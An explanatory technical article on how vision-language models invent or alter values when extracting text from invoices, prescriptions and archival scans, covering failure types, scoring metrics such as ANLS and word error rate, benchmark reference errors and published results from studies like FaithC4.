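# Invented and altered values when vision-language models extract text from documents

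## What is an extractive question, and how can a model's answer to it fail?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and generates text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a few characters) at a time. Businesses and archives use VLMs to extract values from documents, such as the invoice number from a scanned invoice or the total from every receipt in a folder. Previously, they used optical character recognition (OCR) software to convert the text in an image into machine-readable characters, and other software to sort those characters into fields. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes practitioners increasingly replacing those pipelines with VLMs, since one model can handle recognition, layout and question answering together. However, a VLM can return a well-formed, believable value that the page does not contain.

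Invented and altered values matter most for extractive questions, whose correct answer is a string printed or written in the document. "What is the invoice number?" is extractive, but "Is this invoice overdue?" is not, because answering it requires a comparison with today's date. A verbatim answer reproduces the string character for character, and it is correct if it matches the page, even when the page is wrong. If a supplier misspells its own name on its letterhead, the misspelling is the right answer.

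The standard historical example of the task is DocVQA (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, *DocVQA*, 2020), a dataset built from 12,767 page images from an archive of tobacco, food, drug, chemical and fossil-fuel company papers. Remote workers wrote up to ten questions about each page. They were told to ask only questions that the text in the image could answer, and to enter the answer verbatim. A second worker then answered the same questions without seeing the first worker's answers, and the researchers reviewed the cases where the two did not match. Most of the 50,000 questions are mundane, such as the ZIP code on a letter or the date on a seal. Some break the rule, including a published example that asks how many boxed illustrations a page has, where the answer, "9", can't be copied from the page. *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document VisualQuestion Answering* (2021), a report on a contest that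 used the dataset, accordingly describes the answers as text from the image in most cases.

Key information extraction is the same task with the questions fixed in advance. The user names some fields, such as date, supplier and total, and wants the value of each. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes the older form of the task as one query per field: for an image x and a field f, the model M returns y_f = M(x, q(f)), where q(f) is the field turned into a question. Newer systems usually take the whole list of fields as a schema and fill it in one pass. The schema adds a requirement that DocVQA did not have, because a form can leave a field blank. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) defines the task for business documents so that the model must return null for any field the document leaves unanswered. The correct answer for such a field is abstention, which means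 declining to give a value.

A schema can also include fields that are not extractive. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test on Indian outpatient prescriptions, includes a field for each drug's active ingredient. The prescription does not state the ingredient, so the model has to infer it from pharmacology, and a wrong answer is not a copying error.

### How a vision-language model produces an answer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set out the procedure for their model LLaVA, and later models keep its outline.

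The software first cuts the image into small squares called patches. The LLaVA version that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) examines uses 576 of them. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a list of numbers describing what is in it. A second, much smaller component projects these lists into the language model's input space. In LLaVA, this component is a single matrix W, which multiplies the encoder's output Z to give H = W·Z. H holds the "visual tokens", which are the same size as the vectors that represent words. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence.

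According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen3-VL family of open models has the same three parts, but its middle component also merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token. *VTCBench* (2025) calculates that an image of 896 by 896 pixels therefore becomes 784 visual tokens, one for every square of 32 by 32 pixels. On a densely printed page, each square can contain several characters. From this point on, the language model has only vectors that carry information about the letters, more or less completely, and no letters to copy.

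Then the answer comes out, token by token. Liu and colleagues give the probability of a whole answer as a product:

p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × p(x₃ | image, question, x₁, x₂) × …

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Suppose an invoice total is 1,284.50 and the model has already produced "1,284." It now gives "50" a probability of 0.93, "00" a probability of 0.04, and all other tokens combined 0.03. These figures are made up, but a distribution like this is typical. The correct ending, "50", is picked because the evidence from the image outweighed the other influences on the choice, not because a rule excluded "00".

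Each factor in the product depends on the image, the question, the tokens already produced, and what the model learned in training about which text is likely. No factor tests whether the string so far occurs on the page. This learned knowledge of likely text, called the language prior, affects the output even when the image is clear. Training on document images makes the correct string more probable, but other strings remain possible. Earlier tokens also influence later ones, so once the model has produced "Pai", "nts" becomes a strong candidate for the ending even if the page has "Paynts".

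Structured output can still contain wrong values. *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes Donut, an early model of this kind, which generates each field's value between special opening and closing markers. A simple program then converts the result to JSON, a standard format for structured data. The program treats a field as lost if its closing marker is missing, but it accepts a correctly closed field with the wrong total in it.

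### Two older designs

Kim and colleagues wanted to replace a pipeline of three modules. A detector locates text on the page, a recogniser converts it to characters, and a parser arranges the characters into fields, for example by tagging each word as the beginning, the inside or the outside of a field. They objected that each module passes its errors to the next, so if the recogniser misreads a digit, the parser receives the wrong digit.

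That weakness also helps preserve odd spellings. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional OCR transcribes character by character and has no language model to override the image, so it is no more likely to misread an odd spelling than a normal one. It can still make recognition errors. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) found that the OCR program DocTR attempted to reproduce spelling mistakes in typewritten papers from the Uruguayan dictatorship, but sometimes altered the words by misrecognizing them.

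The other older design is the span reader, which answers a question by pointing. *BERT* (2018), the paper on the text model of that name, describes the method for written passages. Training yields two vectors, S for starts and E for ends. For each word i of the passage the model computes a vector Tᵢ that reflects the word in its context, and the probability that the answer starts at word i is

exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ),

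with the same formula, using E, for the end. A candidate answer running from word i to word j scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, with j no earlier than i, and the highest-scoring span wins. What the model returns is a pair of positions; software then copies out the words between them. For passages that may hold no answer, BERT computes a separate "no answer" score, and returns a span only if the best one beats that score by a set margin. Abstention is part of the design.

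Mathew and colleagues applied BERT to DocVQA by running OCR on each page and joining the words into one long string, from top left to bottom right. This string is a text layer, the machine-readable text of a page. The span reader can only output strings found in the text layer, which limits its accuracy. The correct answer appeared somewhere in the text layer for only 87% of the test questions, and even that is an overestimate, since an answer of "2" counts as present if the page has "2020" on it. When they required the answer to match a sequence of OCR tokens, the share was 77%. For the remaining questions, the OCR had misread the answer, its words were out of order, or the answer was never on the page as a string.

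A span reader is guaranteed to copy its answer from the text layer, but that layer may not match the page. Mathew and colleagues show cases in which the models located the right place and still gave a wrong answer because the OCR was wrong there. Feeding OCR text to a generative language model keeps this problem and removes the guarantee that the answer is copied. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), which tests that setup, describes dates, addresses and amounts whose fields were still identifiable but whose values the OCR had corrupted too badly to recover exactly. Some newer systems restore the copying restriction inside a generative model's decoder, but an ordinary VLM has no such restriction.

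### Five failures on one invoice

A fictional invoice from an oddly spelled firm, Halcyonn Paynts Ltd, is dated 03/11/2026 and numbered R7K-41830-Q. At the foot, it lists a subtotal of 1,070.42, tax of 214.08 and a total of 1,284.50. The box for a purchase-order number is empty. A model that copies correctly returns the name, invoice number and total exactly as written, and null for the purchase order. The table gives five ways a model can get this wrong.

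| Field | On the page | Faulty answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | R7K-41830-Q | R7K-47830-Q | Misreading |
| Supplier | Halcyonn Paynts Ltd | Halcyon Paints Ltd | Rewriting |
| Purchase order | (empty) | PO-20419 | Invention |
| Total | 1,284.50 | 1,070.42 | Wrong-field answer |
| Total | 1,284.50 | 1,285 | Paraphrase |

A misreading is a recognition error that does not turn the text into a more familiar word. Here "41830" has become "47830" because 1 and 7 look alike, not because the second number is more plausible. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), a study of receipts and invoices, gives this confusion of digits as an example, and in its error analysis both models got the invoice number wrong more often than any other field. Misreadings occur on cleanly rendered pages as well as poor scans. The clean-page errors illustrated in *How Far Is Document Parsing from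 Solved?* (2026) include a percent sign that became a digit in a financial formula and an extra digit that made a software timeout ten times longer.

Rewriting replaces perfectly legible text, such as "Halcyonn Paynts", with something more usual. Lee and colleagues give the example of a printed "prbolem" returned as "problem". They had made the misspellings themselves, so they could identify rewriting strictly, by checking whether the output matched the original word. Nobody has such an original for a real invoice, so telling rewriting from misreading takes judgement. A model that mistook the y for an i would also output "Paints". Models can be inconsistent too. One that Gardella and colleagues tested corrected the misspelled Spanish word "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone, so one preserved misspelling doesn't show that the model will preserve the next.

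Models can alter numbers in the same way. *From Recognition to Reasoning* reports what it calls "Hallucination for Arithmetic Consistency" on complex invoices, where the items should add up to the total. If a clerk at Halcyonn Paynts had added up an invoice wrongly, a model that returned the correct sum instead of the printed total would have failed at extraction.

An invented value is one for which the document holds no legible evidence. PO-20419, for example, has nothing to support it except that it looks like a purchase-order number. Zhang and colleagues call filling in a blank field the characteristic failure on dense forms. A model can also invent a number when a stain hides the real one. Gardella and colleagues use "hallucination" for both invention and rewriting, defining it as plausible text that either lacks direct visual evidence or contradicts it. Lee and colleagues separate the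 two, which seems better for extraction because the remedies differ. A model should abstain when the box is empty, but not when the box says "Paynts", because then there is legible text to copy.

A wrong-field answer is a value copied correctly from the wrong place on the page. The subtotal 1,070.42 is on the invoice, but it is not the total. A check that only searches the page for the returned string would pass it. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* shows a page of skill scores where the output gave "Prototyping" the 90 from the card beside it instead of its own 92. In *OCR or Not?* (2026), a quantity of 12 comes from the neighbouring row of a table instead of the correct 3. Zhang and colleagues note that forms make this error more likely because they repeat identifiers, dates and amounts in the same format. If the model had put R7K-41830-Q in the empty purchase-order box, that would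 also be a wrong-field answer, since the string appears elsewhere on the page.

A paraphrase has the right content in a changed form, such as 1,284.50 rounded to 1,285 or the supplier's name shortened to "Halcyonn". Whether the change is an error depends on the request, because many schemas ask for dates or amounts in a standard format. Even then, the result depends on how the original value is interpreted. The invoice's date, 03/11/2026, means 3 November in London and 11 March in New York, so a model that returns "2026-11-03" is using the London interpretation.

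Developers already treat several of these failures as separate targets. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), on a small document model from Alibaba, includes a plain-transcription prompt that asks for the text "without translation, paraphrasing, correction, or completion". The model's training for field extraction penalises filling empty fields, putting values in the wrong fields, and leaving out values that are present. *OCR or Not?* gives an example of this last error, a mistaken abstention, in which the model returned an empty string for the delivery-note number 4578. In practice, a mistaken abstention differs from the five failures because it leaves a visible gap.

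### What a wrong value does in a record

Each failure on the invoice causes a different problem. Paying 1,070.42 leaves the supplier short by the amount of the tax. A misread invoice number may result in a payment that nobody can match to a bill, and an invented purchase order may put the cost on someone else's budget. "Halcyon Paints Ltd" has only two wrong letters, but it could be a different company.

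In medicine, invented values are the most worrying errors. *RxScribe Bench* ranks them by the harm they can do. Invented medications come first because they can directly injure a patient. Next are clinical values filled in where the prescription was blank, which mislead, and then made-up administrative details, which are wrong but not dangerous.

Legal and historical records depend on exact wording. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reports an altered legal paragraph number, which would lead anyone relying on it to cite the wrong provision. Gardella and colleagues studied Uruguayan papers from an archive used in human-rights investigations, where a changed name or date can alter the account of what happened to someone. They argue that for such material, a transcription with small recognition errors may be preferable to one that silently corrects the source. Readers who see a garbled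 word know to check the scan, but they may not notice a fluent substitute.

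## How is a copying error measured, and what do the usual scores hide?

Exact match, the strictest score, gives an answer 1 if it equals the annotators' reference answer and 0 otherwise. This fits the definition of a verbatim answer, but an invoice number with one wrong digit gets the same 0 as a number from a different invoice. Mathew and colleagues reported exact match for DocVQA as "accuracy" but chose a more lenient main score, because all OCR makes some mistakes and they did not want a system to lose all credit for a small one.

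Softer scores are based on edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Turning "Halcyon Paints" into "Halcyonn Paynts" takes two edits, inserting an n and replacing the i with a y.

For whole pages of text, researchers usually divide the edits by the length of the reference. The character error rate (CER) is

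CER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, missing and added characters and N is the number of characters in the reference. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula with words. It is often higher, as *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) explains, because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. Neither rate stops at 100%. If the page has "hello" and the model returns "hello world", the WER is 100% and the CER is 120%.

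WER adds up S, D and I, so it can give omission and invention the same score. On a 100-word page, a model that leaves out 20 words has a WER of 20%, and so does a model that copies all 100 and adds 20 of its own. *Hawkeye* (2026), which tests 24 models on hard-to-read text, also reports recall, the share of the page's words that the output contains, and precision, the share of the output's words that the page contains. The first model has 80% recall and 100% precision, while the second has 100% recall and 83% precision.

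### The usual DocVQA score

The usual score for DocVQA is Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity (ANLS). For an answer a and a reference b, the normalised distance is

NL(a, b) = edit distance(a, b) / length of the longer string,

and the score is 1 − NL if NL is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If a question has several reference answers, the best score counts. The ANLS of a model is its average over all questions.

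*Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced ANLS for questions about text in photographs. The paper sets the cut-off where it does because an answer with more than half its characters wrong is probably the wrong piece of text, not a misreading of the right one. The *Document Visual Question Answering Challenge 2020* (2020) adopted ANLS for DocVQA, and papers from late 2026 still use it.

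The score can rate an answer that would mislead an accounts clerk above one the clerk could use. If a model reads a printed total of 1,284.50 as 1,234.50, it makes one edit in eight characters, so NL is 0.125 and the score is 0.875. If it answers "The total is 1,284.50", the value is right, but removing the other words takes 13 edits in a string of 21 characters, so NL is 0.62 and the score is 0.

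| Answer | On the page | Edits / longer length | ANLS | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,234.50 | 1,284.50 | 1/8 | 0.875 | Misreading |
| R7K-47830-Q | R7K-41830-Q | 1/11 | 0.91 | Misreading |
| Halcyon Paints Ltd | Halcyonn Paynts Ltd | 2/19 | 0.89 | Rewriting |
| 1,285 | 1,284.50 | 3/8 | 0.625 | Paraphrase |
| 1,070.42 | 1,284.50 | 5/8 | 0 | Wrong-field answer |
| The total is 1,284.50 | 1,284.50 | 13/21 | 0 | None, only extra words |

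The wrong-field answer gets 0 here only because the subtotal and the total happen to look different. If the invoice, dated 03/11/2026, also had a due date of 03/12/2026, a model that returned the due date as the invoice date would score 0.9.

The score for a single wrong digit also depends on the length of the value. A British international bank account number has 22 characters, so a copy with one wrong digit scores 0.95 even though it is useless for a payment. One wrong digit in a two-digit quantity gives an NL of exactly 0.5 and a score of 0.

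An ANLS of 0.95 could mean that a model got 5% of the questions completely wrong, or that every answer had one wrong character in twenty. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) warns that a gain in ANLS need not mean more exact answers. Partial credit made sense for the models of 2020 that picked answer spans from the output of separate OCR software, because the wrong characters came from that software. A VLM reads the page itself, so the wrong characters are its own copying errors.

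Plain ANLS also has no rule for blank fields. If the reference and the answer are both empty, the formula divides zero by zero. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) therefore adapted the distance so it could include questions with no answer.

Chart scoring is looser still. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) gives the usual rule, which accepts any number within 5% of the reference to allow for rounding. The wrong total 1,234.50 is 3.9% too low, so it would count as correct.

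### What normalisation removes

Most evaluation software normalises strings before comparing them, removing differences that its developers consider unimportant. This can hide the errors that a test of copying should find. *InfographicVQA* (2021) converts answers and references to lower case for both exact match and ANLS, so a model that changes the capitals in a part number is not penalised. *Hawkeye* also strips punctuation. Deleting the punctuation in amounts would turn both 1,284.50 and 128,450 into 128450, hiding a hundredfold error. Stripping units would make 5 mg equal to 5 g. NFKC, a standard Unicode normalisation that some benchmarks apply, turns 10³ into 103.

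Normalisation is legitimate when the user wants a value and doesn't care how it appears on the page. A payment program needs the number, so 1284.50 is as good as 1,284.50. The safe way to compare them is to convert both strings to numbers, units included, because deleting characters can remove ones that matter. If the exact wording also matters, as with names and identifiers, the evaluator should score the original strings as well. For their historical transcriptions, Gardella and colleagues removed formatting marks that models add, such as HTML tags, and collapsed repeated spaces. They kept case, accents, punctuation, hyphens and line breaks.

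### Acceptable answers that count as errors

Strict comparison, by contrast, can count correct answers as errors. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected about 37,000 answers that the official scoring of six benchmarks had counted as errors. They asked a text model, DeepSeek-Chat, whether each one meant the same as the reference answer. In a sample of 570, human reviewers agreed with the model on 97.6% of the answers it had accepted.

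On DocVQA, the judge accepted between 19% and 46% of the errors made by four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Counting those answers as correct raised the models' scores by 1.4 to 2.9 points. For GPT-5.4, tested on only 200 questions, the judge accepted seven of nine errors. In one published example, the reference is "May 3, 2006" and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m."

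A DocVQA error rate therefore shouldn't be read as a rate of wrong values, but the judge's verdict doesn't measure verbatim copying either. The judge received the question, the reference and the answer, but not the image, and compared the answer with the reference for meaning. In the paper's opening example, a model answered "Air France" where the reference had "Airfrance". That is a reasonable answer to a question about an airline. If an invoice had "Airfrance" printed on it, extracting it as "Air France" would alter the text, but a judge that compares meaning might well accept it.

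Fixed rules are safer for extraction. *Keep Images in Sight* extracts the final answer before scoring it, which removes lead-ins such as "The total is". In the study by Ye and colleagues, however, rules for trimming answers recovered only 0.05 points on DocVQA, while listing more acceptable forms of each reference answer recovered 0.47. The official scores were also unstable. Across seven harmless changes to the wording or format of the prompt, an average of 20.4% of DocVQA questions changed between right and wrong for Gemma 3 12B, and 8.5% for InternVL3-8B.

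### Low error rates and invented text in a Uruguayan archive

In 2026, Gardella and colleagues tested OCR systems on 175 document images from the Berrutti Archive, after Uruguay's national human-rights institution authorised the images' release. The archive contains over 3 million pages on microfilm, most from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. They are mainly typewritten reports by government agencies, often with handwritten notes. The scans have only black and white pixels, with heavy noise, and some areas have no readable text.

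Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers tested 17 open-source systems that they could run locally. Four were traditional OCR programs, ten were VLMs built for documents, and three were general-purpose VLMs. If a model accepted a free-form prompt, they told it to preserve spelling, dates and numbers, not to correct or invent anything, and to mark unreadable text as illegible. The table shows six of the results.

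| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, with reasoning | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | General VLM | 3.27% | 10.06% | 9.40% | 24.29% |
| Surya-OCR | Document VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | Document VLM | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% | 43.65% |
| DocTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
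| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

Gardella and colleagues found that every VLM had a better median WER than every traditional OCR program. They conclude that VLMs consistently outperform traditional OCR, but this does not hold for the mean CER, on which DocTR did slightly better than Qwen with reasoning. Qwen's median is 1.72%, and its mean is more than six times as high because it failed badly on a few documents. Some VLMs skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating themselves, often at a long row of dots. These failures are serious, but they do show up in the CER.

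The researchers read the transcriptions and found several kinds of hallucination, which they defined as plausible text that the image did not support. They did not count simple recognition errors, such as reading a worn "e" as a "c". When an area had nothing readable in it, most of the vision-language models whose output they show produced words despite the instruction to mark it as illegible. Different models produced different words, which suggests that the words did not come from the image. In lists of names, models added people who were not on the list, even where the print was clear. They also replaced one person's name with another's and one country with another, usually where the original was legible.

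Such changes barely raise the CER. Suppose a 2,000-character document accuses a man called Pereira, and the model writes Ferreira. Those two edits add 0.1 percentage points to the CER, as much as two missing commas would, but the extracted text now accuses someone else.

The study shows that these errors occur in the output of systems with low error rates, but it doesn't count them, so it can't establish whether the system with the lowest CER invents more or less than the others. Counting them would require a method like the one Gardella and colleagues propose, in which annotators mark the names, dates and identifiers in each document and the evaluator scores those separately.

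### Errors in the reference answers

All these scores depend on the reference being right. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* includes an audit of OmniDocBench, a widely used benchmark for converting document pages into structured text. Version 1.5 has 1,355 pages divided into blocks such as paragraphs, tables and formulas, and 21,353 of those blocks are scored.

The auditors ran two document VLMs on every block. The 8,685 blocks where both models agreed with the reference passed without a human check. People compared the remaining blocks with the page, with Claude's assistance, and confirmed 2,580 errors, or 12.08% of the scored blocks.

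Nearly three quarters of the errors in the references were character substitutions, probably left over from OCR software used in the original annotation. One reference has "Submlsslon" where the page has "Submission", so a model that copies the page correctly loses marks and appears to have corrected a typo. In a table, the reference has "-0.154" where the page has "-15.4%", so a correct copy is again marked wrong.

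The true number of errors could be higher. If an annotator and both VLMs silently corrected the same misspelling on the page, all three agreed, so nobody checked it. The auditors also ignored case in their comparisons, so they could not detect wrong capitals.

Correcting the references barely changed the scores. Of the four models the auditors rescored, MinerU2.5-Pro improved the most on text, with its normalised edit distance falling from 0.037 to 0.036. This gives limited support to the auditors' argument that the rankings are unreliable because the leading models are only one or two points apart. The audit counts a reference paragraph with one wrong letter as an error, but that letter hardly affects the edit distance. Under exact match, the same letter would make a correct answer count as wrong, so reference errors matter much more for tests of verbatim copying.

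At the time of the audit, 98% of the 2,580 errors remained in the latest public release, and the maintainers had properly fixed 13. OmniDocBench has since grown to 1,651 pages in version 1.6, according to *P2TPO* (2026). The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that scores are comparable only within one version.

Errors in the reference answers can also make a high score misleading. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong in a benchmark for sorting documents into categories. A model that scores 98.8% accuracy on that benchmark must reproduce most of the wrong labels.

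Benchmark developers usually look for reference errors where models score badly. *ParseBench-2* (2026) reviewed each system's lowest-scoring pages in at least three rounds. *Granite Docling V2* (2026) collected passages where several strong VLMs agreed but differed from the reference. Both methods are efficient but poor at finding references that contain the same mistakes as the models' output. They also give no overall error rate, which would require checking randomly chosen items. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own corrections, which came from questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong.

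### Separate rates and their denominators

Sound measurement of extraction starts with annotators recording whether each field's value is legible, illegible or absent on the page. The evaluator can then report at least four rates, each with its own denominator.

| Rate | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Empty answers where the page has a legible value | Fields with a legible value |
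| Invention | Values with no legible evidence on the page | Fields that are blank or illegible |
| Wrong field | Values copied from elsewhere on the page | Fields for which the model returned a value |
| Altered form | Misreadings, rewritings and paraphrases | Fields with a legible value for which the model returned a value |

Software can do part of the sorting by searching the page's text for each wrong answer, though a short string such as "12" may appear elsewhere by chance. A model may also invent a value when a legible one was available. Those cases need a separate count because the table's denominator excludes them.

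The same errors can produce very different rates, depending on the denominator. Suppose 1,000 invoices have a box for a purchase-order number, and 100 of the boxes are empty. A model fills 40 of the empty boxes with made-up numbers and returns a value for 890 of the other 900. Its invention rate is 40% of the empty boxes, 4% of all the invoices, or 4.3% of the 930 values it returned. The first rate measures how often the model fills an empty box, and the last measures how many of the returned numbers are made up.

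Whole-page transcription has no fields, but an evaluator can still measure omission and invention separately. *Granite Docling V2* matches passages in the output to the reference, then reports unmatched reference text as "missed" and unmatched output as "extra". *METATR* (2026), a benchmark for printed and handwritten text in many languages, analyses hallucination separately from accuracy.

A study also needs to state how it scores documents for which a system returns nothing. Lee and colleagues excluded them because they were comparing the same model on normal and misspelled pages, and different failures in each condition would have distorted the comparison. *Evidence Units* (2026) compared two programs, one of which failed on one page and the other on 13. It gave those pages a score of zero, because excluding them would have favoured the program that failed more often. It also compared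 the programs on the 1,341 pages that both had processed.

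## How often do models change text that is plainly legible?

Counting the words a model changes requires legible pages whose exact text is known. Scans of real documents rarely meet both conditions. FaithC4, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues released in July 2026, avoids this problem by generating its pages from known text.

Lee and colleagues took 1,455 passages of web text (500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean), each short enough for one page. They altered about 5% of the characters and rendered the result as a clean page in nine-point type. The reference answer is the altered text. Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Look-alike substitution swaps letters for ones with similar shapes, giving "stsndord", while random substitution produces strings such as "xkpmewqi". An average English page has 599 words, and 25 to 46 of them differ from the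 original, depending on the method. Each passage also has an unaltered version for comparison.

The two versions of a page share the same font, size and layout, but differ in how likely their letter sequences are. A model that copies "standard" correctly can evidently make out nine-point letters, so poor visibility does not explain why it fails on "sdanartd". Blurring the page would not support this inference, because the blurred text may be illegible to any reader.

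Words altered by look-alike substitution are not always plainly legible. The researchers say that some swaps, such as "rn" for "m", are indistinguishable at normal reading sizes, so a model may return the original word simply because it misread the letters. In an earlier study, Lee and colleagues found that when Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, misread look-alike words in research papers, about 15% of its errors matched the original word. None of its errors on scrambled words did, which makes scrambling the cleaner test of rewriting.

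### English results by system

Lee and colleagues tested eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs built for documents and two traditional OCR programs. They asked the general-purpose models to extract all the text and output nothing else, but didn't mention that the text might contain errors. The table gives each system's word error rate (WER) on unaltered English pages, then the percentage-point rise in WER on altered ones.

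| System | Type | WER, unaltered | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | General VLM | 0.34% | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| docTR | Traditional OCR | 0.55% | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 0.31% | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Document VLM | 0.16% | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | General VLM | 2.46% | +0.97 | +1.65 | +0.68 |
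| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Document VLM | 0.14% | +1.40 | +1.10 | +0.21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | 0.40% | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General VLM | 0.22% | +2.29 | +1.95 | +0.81 |
| Gemma4-E4B | General VLM | 0.67% | +2.44 | +2.23 | +0.79 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | Document VLM | 3.04% | +2.47 | +1.39 | +0.53 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Document VLM | 1.48% | +3.19 | +1.70 | +0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 0.30% | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 |
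| olmOCR-2-7B | Document VLM | 0.25% | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| Gemma4-E2B | General VLM | 0.87% | +3.44 | +3.13 | +1.13 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 1.38% | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

InternVL3.5-4B did worst. Its error rate rose by up to 6.90 points on altered pages, or about 41 more word errors on an average page. The error rate rose by at most 0.72 points for traditional OCR and 0.23 for Gemini-3-Flash. Accuracy on unaltered pages was a poor predictor of these increases. LightOnOCR-2-1B and Qwen3.5-4B were both more accurate than docTR on unaltered pages, but their error rates rose far more on altered ones.

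Lee and colleagues describe three tiers of robustness, with traditional OCR first, document VLMs second and general-purpose VLMs last. They attribute this order to the strength of each system's language prior. The tiers overlap a good deal, though. Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model, was as robust as traditional OCR. Under scrambling, the performance of olmOCR-2-7B, a document VLM, dropped more than that of six of the eight general-purpose models.

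Random substitution appears the least harmful partly because it alters fewer words. It changes every letter of a word, so it reaches 5% of the characters after about 25 words, whereas scrambling takes about 44. Qwen3-VL-4B's rise was 2.5 times as large under scrambling as under random substitution, but scrambling also altered 1.8 times as many words, which accounts for much of the difference.

Small gaps between systems probably mean little. Lee and colleagues report that scrambling produces a rise of 3.31 points for Qwen3-VL-4B in their main results, but 2.04 points in their comparison of model sizes. They do not explain the difference.

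### How much of the rise is rewriting?

Lee and colleagues separated rewriting from other mistakes by sorting the errors on altered words according to what the model wrote. They labelled an error "rewritten" if the model output the original, unaltered word. The other errors were near misses within two edits of the printed string, looser matches, and unrelated words. On scrambled English pages, olmOCR-2-7B had the highest share of rewritten errors, at 58.63%.

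The rewritten share is a percentage of a model's errors on scrambled words. Lee and colleagues discuss it as a percentage of all scrambled words, and at one point give a maximum of 65%, which doesn't match any figure in their table. But each row of the table adds up to 100% without a category for words copied correctly, so the denominator can't include correct copies. The share of all scrambled words that a model restored is therefore its rewritten share multiplied by its error rate on scrambled words, which Lee and colleagues report separately. For olmOCR-2-7B, that is 58.63% of 4.81%, or 2.8%.

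The next table shows the same calculation for nine systems. Its last two columns give the error rates for ordinary words, first on unaltered pages and then for the unaltered words on scrambled pages.

| System | Errors that restored the original | Error rate, scrambled words | Scrambled words restored | Error rate, unaltered pages | Error rate, unaltered words on scrambled pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
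| olmOCR-2-7B | 58.63% | 4.81% | 2.8% | 0.42% | 3.76% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 53.69% | 1.96% | 1.1% | 0.36% | 1.66% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 46.37% | 10.40% | 4.8% | 1.34% | 7.89% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 35.45% | 5.54% | 2.0% | 0.84% | 4.03% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.33% | 3.95% | 1.2% | 0.40% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23.99% | 3.37% | 0.8% | 0.73% | 2.45% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 7.87% | 4.03% | 0.3% | 1.90% | 3.66% |
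| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 0.60% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| Tesseract | 0% | 0.69% | 0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |

Rewrites make up the largest share of errors for olmOCR-2-7B and LightOnOCR-2-1B, both document VLMs, which complicates the claim that general-purpose models rewrite most. InternVL3.5-4B, a general-purpose model, does rewrite the most per scrambled word, but olmOCR-2-7B comes second. LightOnOCR-2-1B makes few errors, but more than half of its errors on scrambled words are correctly spelled words that a reader would not question. By contrast, 77% of Tesseract's errors were near misses, which usually look wrong.

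Restoring scrambled words accounts for little of the rise in word error rate (WER). On a page with about 44 scrambled words, InternVL3.5-4B restored about two of them but made roughly 41 additional errors. Most of the other errors were on unaltered words.

Lee and colleagues report the largest increase among general-purpose VLMs for Qwen3-VL-4B, whose error rate on unaltered words rose 7.3-fold, from 0.40% on clean pages to 2.93% on scrambled ones. By the same calculation, olmOCR-2-7B's rate rose ninefold. Unaltered words make up 93% of a scrambled page, so for Qwen3-VL-4B they account for about nine in ten of the additional errors. If the effect carries over to invoices, an oddly spelled supplier name could make a model less reliable on the address and amounts around it.

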